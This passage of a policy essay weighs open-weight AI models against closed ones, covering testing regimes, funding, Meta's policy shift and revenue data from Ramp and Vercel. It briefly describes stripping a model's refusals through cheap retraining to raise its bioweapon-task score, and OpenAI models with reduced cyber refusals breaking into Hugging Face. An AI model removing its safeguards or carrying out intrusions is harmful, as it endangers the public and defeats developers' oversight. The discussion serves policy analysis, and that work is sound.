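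The two companies gave up little by signing. The letter opposes restrictions and asks governments for shared datasets, evaluation tools and more computing power for researchers, but it doesn't commit any signatory to publishing a model. The companies' signatures are therefore weak evidence that open rivals do them no harm. The signatories' interests don't show that their safety arguments are wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to cases that an outsider can check, such as the Hugging Face defence, than to the number of signatories.

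### Brooks's case for openness at the frontier

Some developers accept open models as long as they stay a step behind closed ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, two days before GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks objected that companies were making it a general rule, on the basis of uncertain risks, to keep open models behind the frontier and release only closed models at it.

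Brooks accepts that open models can be misused and that released weights cannot be recalled, but he denies that the developer has to be the main line of defence. A business that builds a product on the model can filter requests, a bank can block a suspicious payment, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it. He would permit powerful open models by default. A government could restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce, and only on evidence that met a minimum standard of confidence.

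He argues that frontier models in particular should be open because older models are not an adequate substitute. If the economy comes to need frontier AI and only a handful of companies provide it, businesses and public agencies will rent something they can't inspect, adapt or control, which he calls digital feudalism. He adds that customers using a closed model have to trust the provider's promises about privacy, while those who run an open model need not send their data to the developer.

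The weakest part of Brooks's argument is his dated claim that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". The breach of Hugging Face eleven months later makes that hard to maintain for cyberattacks. But his rule about evidence doesn't depend on what the evidence showed in 2025, and someone could accept the rule and conclude that a particular model now fails it. Brooks himself was willing to require independent evaluations before release, which brings him fairly close to those who would base the decision on how dangerous a model proves to be in testing.

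He also reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. He reasonably takes these as a sign of lively experimentation, but models adapted from the same base model may also have its flaws, as NTIA feared.

### How open-weight models are paid for

Somebody has to pay to train a model that others can use for free. Artzi points out that this is where AI differs most from open-source software. Programmers can donate their labour to a software project, but training a model also requires a great deal of hardware and electricity. Open models bring in little money to cover these costs, even though they do about a third of the world's AI work, according to Mozilla figures that Krikorian cites.

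A developer can pay for open-weight models by selling something else that people need to use them. Nvidia can give away its Nemotron models because whoever runs them needs chips. Alibaba publishes Qwen and sells managed access to it through its cloud business. The model doesn't have to make money itself, as long as it brings enough customers to a product that does.

A developer can also charge for hosting its own open model. Moonshot sells API access and subscriptions, and a China specialist at the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that it can keep doing so once other companies host Kimi K3. Publishing the weights also lets the model run on computing power those companies have already bought, which matters to Moonshot because it had to turn subscribers away after three days. But this spreads the model more reliably than it brings in money, since Moonshot has to compete with the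 other hosts on price.

According to Artzi and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, state support probably helps pay for China's open models, although Artzi stresses that outsiders can't tell how much the laboratories depend on it. He adds that, if the accusations of distillation are true, open developers rely partly on training that closed developers' customers paid for. In that case, a loss of income at closed developers would eventually slow the open models too.

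A newer company may also publish its weights to enter a market in which it can't yet sell much. Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much this kind of future benefit is worth. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each one. They scored a model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely others could adapt and run it. The estimated effect of greater openness on adoption is

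6.453 − 14.923 × q

where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For the median observation, with a quality of 0.169, the effect is about +3.9, so more openness attracts developers. It falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43, and for the strongest model in the data, at 0.575, it is about −2.1. Jamison and Yu suggest that many developers can't afford to run the largest models themselves, and so gain less from being allowed to.

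They then asked what would make the companies' choices profitable. Openness brought immediate benefits worth less than half its immediate costs. In their model, future gains account for the rest, because developers who build on an open model produce data, fixes and experience that improve its successor. A hundred more developers were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Of the four owners they compared, only the Qwen team showed a clear short-run gain. Openness tended to decline as models approached the frontier.

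The study provides limited evidence on the dispute over weights, for two reasons. Every model in the data had public weights, so the differences in openness come from licences, data and documentation. The study's model also explains openness by commercial returns alone. If a company published partly because of a state subsidy or its founders' belief in openness, the method could count that motive as expected future profit.

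Still, the pattern makes commercial sense, because a company that is behind has little to sell and a lot to gain from attention, while a company near the front can charge for access. Companies may therefore have the strongest reason to stop publishing the open models that would take the most income from closed developers. That makes the supply of open models less dependable, but it also makes a legal restriction less necessary for protecting income. Kimi K3 shows that some companies will publish a strong model anyway.

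### Meta's change of policy

Meta is the main example of a company that reconsidered releasing its weights. It popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and its chief executive said in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. NTIA's report that year cited a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that large developers might later withdraw their commitments to openness, once they had gained enough from other people's work and smaller rivals could no longer compete. By August 2025, as AI Frontiers recounts, Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models private. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes this as part of a wider trend, in which Alibaba was releasing some models only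 through its API and Mistral was attaching conditions to commercial use.

Meta's Muse Spark is closed, but the company released Muse Glimmer with open weights on 10 August 2026, as Hindustan Times reported. Meta now decides model by model whether to release weights, much as OpenAI and Google do. Three days after the Glimmer release, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) named Meta as a source of American open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard guest lecture from October, groups Muse with Llama among the open families.

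The usual reply to the worry about withdrawal is that other companies will step in, and so far they have. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists eight from 2023 and 2024, four of them from Meta. It lists ten from January 2025 to August 2026, none from Meta and nine from Chinese developers. Companies kept releasing open-weight models after Meta's retreat, but the supply now comes largely from one country, where a change in government policy could affect every developer at once. Published models would remain available, but they would become less useful to researchers and defenders as the frontier advanced.

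Two proposals aim to make the supply of open models steadier. Recht wants technology companies to form a consortium that pays for the computing power to train models with open weights, code and training data. He thinks this would cost each member very little, partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot "arguably" trained models for under ten million dollars, though he admits that nobody has precise figures. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving closed developers the antitrust protection they want for cooperating against security threats, on the condition that they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

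### Paying for the model but not for its safety

Funding for an open model does not necessarily pay for making it safe. Nvidia sells the same chips whether or not a model has good safeguards, and strict safeguards may put off some of the developers a company hopes to attract by publishing weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each developer decides for itself whether a model is fit for release, with no shared standards, and the results vary. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests have found Chinese open models far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

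Defenders of open weights can point to open-weight developers that spend on safety. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety tests, and on 27 July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members plan to build and share open security tools. Defenders can also correctly reply that closed developers' income doesn't guarantee safety spending either, but that doesn't show that openness does better.

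Their stronger reply is that the publisher doesn't have to pay for all the safety work. A university can study a published model on its own budget, and a bank that runs one can pay for its own security tests. This may spread the cost over many more organisations than a closed developer could hire. But as with paid upkeep of closed models, this approach works much less well for harm to strangers than for faults that hurt the organisation paying.

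Public researchers have a better motive but far less money. NTIA compared the $2.6 billion requested over six years for a national AI research facility with the more than $7 billion Meta expected to spend on processors in 2024 alone. Free weights save these researchers the cost of training a model, but they still have to pay to run it, which is expensive for a model the size of Kimi K3.

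## The view that tested danger, not openness, should decide

Whether a model is free to download does not determine whether it is dangerous. People who take the third position in this dispute therefore want governments to test what a model can do, and to limit its release only if the tests reveal serious danger. They would not consider developers' income in making that decision.

An open-weight model that drafts contracts very well but is useless to attackers may take a lot of business from closed developers. Anyone who wants to protect those developers' safety budgets would then have a reason to restrict it, but a regulator concerned only with danger would not. Kimi K3 may have been partly such a case, since customers rushed to it while government testers found its cyber capabilities well below the frontier. A full test would also have to cover biology, where the result could be different.

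### Anthropic's statement of 27 July

Dario Amodei took this position in Anthropic's statement answering the industry's open letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost users nothing beyond the computing power to run them. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will overtake the United States in AI. This has little to do with openness, since such a government might keep its most dangerous model secret. Open weights matter mainly to his second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems.

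He asked for three measures:

- Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei thinks China can't train more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so controls address the first fear directly. They also help with the second by slowing the training of models beyond the reach of American law.
- Action against industrial-scale distillation, which in his view can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips.
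- Mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Only the testing rule makes release depend on whether tests find a model dangerous. Chip controls and action on distillation would hold back Chinese open-weight developers even if every model they published was harmless, and closed American developers would gain commercially. Amodei defends both measures on national security grounds. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that this amounts to worrying about the wrong state having the capability, which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument.

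Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. He disputed its claims that broad access favours defenders and that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, especially in biology, where he worries that attackers will have the advantage.

Testers can find out whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but they can't observe before release how many flaws outside researchers will find in it, or whether more defenders than attackers will use it. A rule based only on dangerous capabilities therefore accounts for the possible harm from a release but not the possible benefit to safety, which is what the letter's signatories care about most.

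### Which models, and what happens if they fail

Proposals for mandatory testing differ on which developers they cover. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and the ability to automate research that could worsen these risks. An independent evaluator would then review each developer's risk assessment.

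These limits are hard to reconcile with the July promise to test all sufficiently capable models. A developer that gives its best model away may earn little, and if it also trains cheaply, it could stay outside the rules no matter how dangerous the model is. The framework does suggest that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

The proposals also differ on what should happen when a model fails a test. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei wanted the government to have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a weaker power that month. It would make CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main institution for frontier safety. According to quotations collected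 by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could only recommend changes. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that a developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer of a closed model could still act on a late recommendation, but if the model were open, people would already have copied the weights.

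In July an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open models as part of wider access to AI, but within a national framework. The spokesperson did not explain how this would work. OpenAI's head of global affairs gave some of the detail in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, which would cover the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems and exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier. He also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response.

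Lehane also expects open models to get closer and closer to today's frontier. A rule aimed at whoever leads could miss dangerous open models, because its threshold rises as the leaders advance. If the best closed model can help an amateur break into a power station this year, an open model that can do the same next year may no longer count as frontier, although it is just as useful to the attacker. A rule about danger needs a fixed threshold for each harm.

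Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body in July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whatever their origin and whether open or closed. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 federal bill with stronger penalties. The bill would bar developers from deploying covered models, including by open-source release, unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations.

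The White House's voluntary framework exempts models from testing if their weights are open. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called the exemption a setback for Amodei. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and thought any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

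### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

A pass-or-fail test leaves no option between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describe intermediate steps in *Beyond the Binary*. They finished it in July 2025, a year before Kimi K3, and worried that companies were making incompatible decisions about similar models. Anthropic had flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons development, while DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that such benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests.

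Their scheme starts with an assessment of what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as an attempt to make a chemical weapon. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and set the thresholds, with help from specialists in each kind of threat and perhaps from security agencies with classified knowledge. The developer could present its evidence as a safety case, which links precise claims about safety to the findings that support them. The result determines how the developer may release the model:

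| Finding | Permitted release |
|---|---|
| Low risk under a credible standard | Anyone may download the weights |
| Risk above the threshold, with clear scientific benefit | Approved researchers may download the weights |
| Users need to experiment, but not to hold the weights | Users may run the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach |
| No safe form of release | None |

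A developer may publish the weights only if there is credible evidence that it can reduce the risks effectively. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Ben Brooks would allow publication unless somebody showed an unacceptable risk. The two rules give opposite answers when the evidence is poor, as it often is for a new kind of model.

The scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so the one in this example is invented. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model called Larch. Testers give it 100 laboratory problems that somebody making a biological weapon would have to solve, and the threshold is 40 correct answers. Larch refuses most of them and solves 6. The testers then retrain it cheaply to stop refusing, and it solves 55. Anyone with the weights could do the same, so 55 is the score that counts, and the developer can't offer Larch as an open download.

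Larch is also useful for vaccine research, so approved scientists may download it if they keep it secure, and other people can use it in a sandbox. Later the developer tries machine unlearning, a way of removing particular knowledge from a trained model. When the testers retrain the new version, it solves only 25 problems, so the developer may publish it. A successor scores 90 and nobody can find a way to make it safe, so it stays private, even if it would have been the most popular free model in the world.

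The tier for approved researchers becomes less secure as more people join it, because a single leak makes the weights openly available. If 1,000 people hold copies and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent. This tier therefore probably suits small groups better than the whole research community.

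The intermediate tiers also cost money, because somebody has to check credentials, run the sandbox and watch for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* expects developers committed to openness to pay for this. That may be hard for a developer that published its weights because it had little to sell.

### Why the same test falls harder on open weights

Suppose the developer of the original Larch sells access through an API instead, keeps the refusals in place, and watches for customers who try to get round them. Outsiders can't retrain the model, so the relevant score may be close to 6. In that case, Larch passes the test it failed as a download, even though the weights and the threshold are the same.

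*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this difference a principle. Testers should assess a closed model as its provider intends to run it, including its monitoring, but assess an open one by the most a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through retraining. An open-weight model therefore crosses the danger threshold with less capability at release than a closed one. Anthropic's framework has a similar effect because it would assess the risk of models as deployed and give credit for active safeguards. Anthropic also promises the same standards for equally capable models, but those standards will produce different results if one of the models can be downloaded.

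Mistakes are also more serious with open weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that checks before an open release therefore matter more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that people will retrain a published model, merge it with others and connect it to software that acts by itself, and that the original evaluation doesn't cover the results. If a new retraining method raised the published Larch from 25 to 45, nobody could bring it back below the threshold. A careful tester might therefore demand a score of 20 or less before publication. Open models would then face a stricter limit as well as harsher scoring.

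Supporters of testing can reply that the rule treats open and closed models differently because their risks differ. This is a good reply, as long as testers are equally sceptical about closed models. A closed model's score of 6 depends on the host keeping its safeguards on and its weights secret. Mishcon de Reya points out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with their cyber refusals deliberately reduced, and that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. A fair assessment would add the risks of theft and of the developer's own use to a closed model's score. Anthropic's framework goes some way towards this by requiring security programmes and reports on internal use.

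Testers also have to decide whether to measure a model's total danger or only the danger it adds to what people can already download. When OpenAI assessed its open gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to hinder an attacker who could use one of those. However, if every developer considers only added danger, the least cautious publisher sets the standard for everyone.

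A test for danger might stop many of the same models as a rule meant to protect income, because skill at programming both attracts customers and helps with cyberattacks. But a developer can pass the danger test by making its model resist retraining, and Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic that might help with this. The same work would not satisfy a rule meant to protect income, because a safer model threatens closed developers' income just as much, and perhaps more.

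### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open models as competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks compared a testing agency to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he did not expect to adopt the same constraints.

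Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He notes that although large restaurant chains find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But an inspector can close an unsafe restaurant after it opens, so restaurants don't need to prove as much in advance as a publisher of model weights would.

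The exemptions answer much of the criticism, but small developers with powerful models remain a problem. A rule that exempts small companies may miss a dangerous open model, while one that exempts only weak models makes a small company with a strong model pay for the tests. If the tests cost $5 million, they would take 0.01% of annual income from a developer with $50 billion, but a quarter from one with $20 million. Lawfare reports that startups already dispute whether exemptions for companies with less than $500 million in revenue spare them the burden of compliance. Anthropic's framework suggests funding independent evaluators with government or pooled industry money, which could ease this problem if the money also covered smaller developers' tests.

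A graded rule is another possible answer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. Only the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed outside body for continuous assessment. This would spare small developers the heaviest costs, but their models would also get less scrutiny, which is hard to justify if danger is supposed to determine how strict the rules are.

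Who sets the thresholds could matter as much as who is exempt. Mishcon de Reya thinks exemption by capability is the right structure but that AI laboratories shouldn't calibrate it alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading laboratories would fund the testing body under Hassabis's plan. But according to Axios, independent experts would hold a majority on its board, and open-source developers would also have representatives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for leaving the threshold definitions, measurement methods and assessors still to be developed. Until these exist, nobody can check whether a threshold distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones or merely separates a few companies from their competitors.

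A purely American test would also be hard to apply to foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why they would submit to American approval, since the only incentive in Hassabis's plan is access to the American market. If Moonshot refused, American businesses could not use its next model, but an attacker could still download it. The test would have the same weakness as the ban on business use that Amodei rejected. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation may be possible because the Chinese government also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

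## Whether open models reduce closed developers' income

Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) when it applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all published strong open models during that year, so open rivals didn't stop Anthropic from growing fourteenfold. But the third step of the income claim is about whether Anthropic would have earned more without them, which is much harder to find out.

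The second step, that income depends on closed weights, is easier to accept, at least for Anthropic. The company says that substantially all its revenue comes from its AI tools. An AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie notes that Anthropic has no advertising business like Google's or cloud business like Microsoft's to fall back on. Around 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can spend less without cancelling anything. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, other hosts could soon sell the same model, and these customers could switch to them quickly. The second step is weaker for Google, which could lose the income from its models and still be very profitable.

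### Anthropic's growth and prices

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45 percent from the second to the third. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. These figures imply that quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third. Growth therefore slowed in dollars too, not only as a percentage of a larger base.

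The slowdown may have continued. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks what its American business customers spend on AI. In October, their spending on Anthropic's tokens grew by 0.5 percent and on OpenAI's by 2.1 percent, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Growth of 45 percent a quarter would be about 13 percent a month. However, Ramp's customers are only part of Anthropic's market, and these figures cover only one month.

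AI model prices have fallen sharply. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September, two months after OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 percent. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). Frontier models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance has dropped 97 percent since the end of 2024.

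Lower prices reduce income only if use doesn't grow enough to make up for them. After a 20 percent cut, a developer needs 25 percent more use to earn the same amount. A Morningstar analyst told AFP that even a 90 percent cut would not shrink total spending on AI, provided use kept growing at its current pace. In Ramp's October figures, which are less favorable to developers, AI spending rose by 1.65 percent over the last month while the average price per token fell by 21 percent. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses used nearly 30 percent more tokens.

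Anthropic warns investors in the filing that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". If the income claim is right, differentiation should narrow, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the narrowing has begun. The warning also applies to closed rivals as much as open ones. Anthropic adds that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt them, but this risk concerns lead time more than income.

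Some customers talk about leaving. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that some open models were as good "without the price tag", and called the risk of businesses switching existential. But Anthropic reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent as of September, which means that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend roughly $900 as a group, including those who cut back or left. Because the rate covers a full year, it could hide a fall in spending over the summer.

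Zvi attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter mostly to causes other than open models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's data retention terms for its Fable model put some of them off, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some people also claim that demand is seasonal. Zvi expected Opus 5.5 to restore growth in the fourth quarter. If he is right, Anthropic's main problem was competition from another closed developer.

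### The open-closed lag

The price a closed developer can charge depends partly on how far open models lag behind its own. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

Epoch combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier to 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the frontier of five months earlier. No better open model appeared by the end of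 May, so the lag grew to a little over six months.

Epoch's headline figure is lower because the scores are uncertain. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of these samples, which is generous to the open model. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

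Both figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly in photographs.

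Until the spring, open models were not catching up. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months. Stanford HAI (2026), an institute that publishes a yearly report on AI, found that the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. This may have changed over the summer. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work. GPT-6 Astra then advanced the frontier in September. Epoch's current estimate covers a period that ended before Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra were released, although AFP was still citing it in late October.

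Four months is a long time in this market. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Vercel, whose service for developers is described below, found that a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). Under the simplifying assumption that use of a closed model halves every six weeks from release, only 14 percent of its lifetime use remains after 17 weeks, or about four months. A free model that matches it then can draw away little of its use, because most customers have already moved on, often to a newer closed model.

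An open model that trails a closed one can still reduce the closed developer's income before it catches up. In jessicata's revenue formula, a free model that is nearly as good limits what the developer can charge from the first day. Because each model is soon outdated, a closed developer also has to keep releasing better ones to protect its income, which conflicts with using that income to give safety work more time.

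### How distillation may shorten the lag

To teach a model to write software or carry out long tasks, a developer has to set up problems, let the model attempt them many times and reward what works. This takes a lot of computing power and trial and error. With distillation, a competitor can instead buy worked examples from another developer's model. The competitor still needs a strong base model and its own computing power, and it can't start until that model is on sale. Distillation can therefore bring a competitor closer to the frontier, but it is a poor way to get ahead of it.

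A competitor pays little for the copied answers compared with their value to it. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about the industry, puts the price of Anthropic's Fable 5 at $20 per million tokens, so 10 billion tokens cost $200,000. An ordinary customer uses an answer once, while a competitor can train a model on it and sell the resulting ability to everybody. Anthropic can't charge the competitor more without knowing who it is, and raising the price for all customers would drive some of them to cheaper models.

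In the example with the six-week half-life, shortening the lag from 17 weeks to 9 would raise the share of use that a free rival could still take from 14 to 35 percent. How much distillation shortens the lag is unknown. Amodei and Moonshot disagree, and Epoch's method measures the lag without separating its causes.

Anthropic estimates in its filing that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Mint (2026), carrying an article from Barron's, gives revenue for those months as $33 billion, so the share amounts to between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. The journalist infers that this is likely to include revenue from other laboratories training on Claude's answers, but the policies and terms also cover many other kinds of conduct, so the total doesn't show how much came from those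 laboratories.

Distillation was probably a small part of that revenue, since the American security agencies mentioned only billions of tokens. Even 900 billion tokens, all bought from Anthropic at $20 per million, would have cost $18 million, or about 1 percent of the lower estimate. Unless the agencies greatly understated the volume, most of the money came from other violations. The share also leaves out customers Anthropic never caught, so it isn't an upper limit on distillation.

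Stopping violators also costs money. Anthropic continues to earn revenue from customers it suspects of violations while it investigates them, and it acknowledges that stricter enforcement could affect its revenue and growth. Stricter enforcement looks worthwhile against distillation, because the sales given up are small and the lead a developer could lose may be worth a great deal.

A ban on publishing weights would not prevent distillation. A company that distilled Claude could keep its model closed and sell access at half the price. If distillation is what threatens closed developers' income, the remedy is to detect and block it, whether or not the company publishes its weights.

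### Use and spending on Vercel

Vercel's AI Gateway lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Its records of tokens and prices show how customers divide their work between open and closed models. In April, open models handled 11 percent of the tokens by Vercel's first count and 13 percent by a later one. The table's June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

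| 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of an average closed token, as a multiple of an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| September | 71% | 23% | 8 |

Open models' share of use is larger than their share of spending because their tokens are much cheaper. If customers had used 100 tokens in August and spent $100, the 56 open tokens would have cost $14, or 25 cents each, and the 44 closed ones $86, or nearly $2 each. A customer who uses an open model to sort a million emails and a closed one to write a difficult program will be a heavy user of open models but will pay most of the money to the closed developer.

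The July report shows this division within programming, the largest use. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel's analysts conclude that DeepSeek and Claude Opus were never competing. They think Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 were the first open models to take a meaningful share of the work that previously went only to closed developers. These two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek and accounted for the entire rise in open models' share of spending that month.

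They also describe demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted", which would be good for closed developers. But their only evidence is that use of Moonshot's older models fell slightly when Kimi K3 arrived, which doesn't show whether Kimi K3's users would otherwise have paid for Claude.

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway barely changed over the summer, from 65 percent in July to 64 percent in August, when open models already handled over half the tokens. Google lost most of the share that closed developers gave up in July. But by Vercel's November report, Anthropic's share had fallen to about 32 percent, half its December level, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenAI's share rose from about 9 to 15 percent over the same period, so another closed developer took some of what Anthropic lost. Open models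 probably took a good deal of it too, since their share of spending had grown from under 4 percent to 23 percent by September. This is the best evidence that open models now compete for spending as well as tokens.

### The 2025 study by Nagle and Yue

The Linux Foundation's figure that closed models receive 96 percent of revenue on OpenRouter comes from a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Closed models handled only about 80 percent of the tokens. Nagle and Yue combined the marketplace's records of use and prices with benchmark scores to look for cases where people used a closed model even though an open one cost less and scored at least as well. They estimated that if the pattern held across the whole market, moving all this use to open models would save customers about $25 billion a year.

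On the platforms these studies cover, closed models' share of tokens fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in September 2026, while their share of spending fell only from 96 to 77 percent. Part of the change may reflect differences between OpenRouter's and Vercel's customers rather than a shift over time. Nagle and Yue also used data from a period when open models were a small part of the market.

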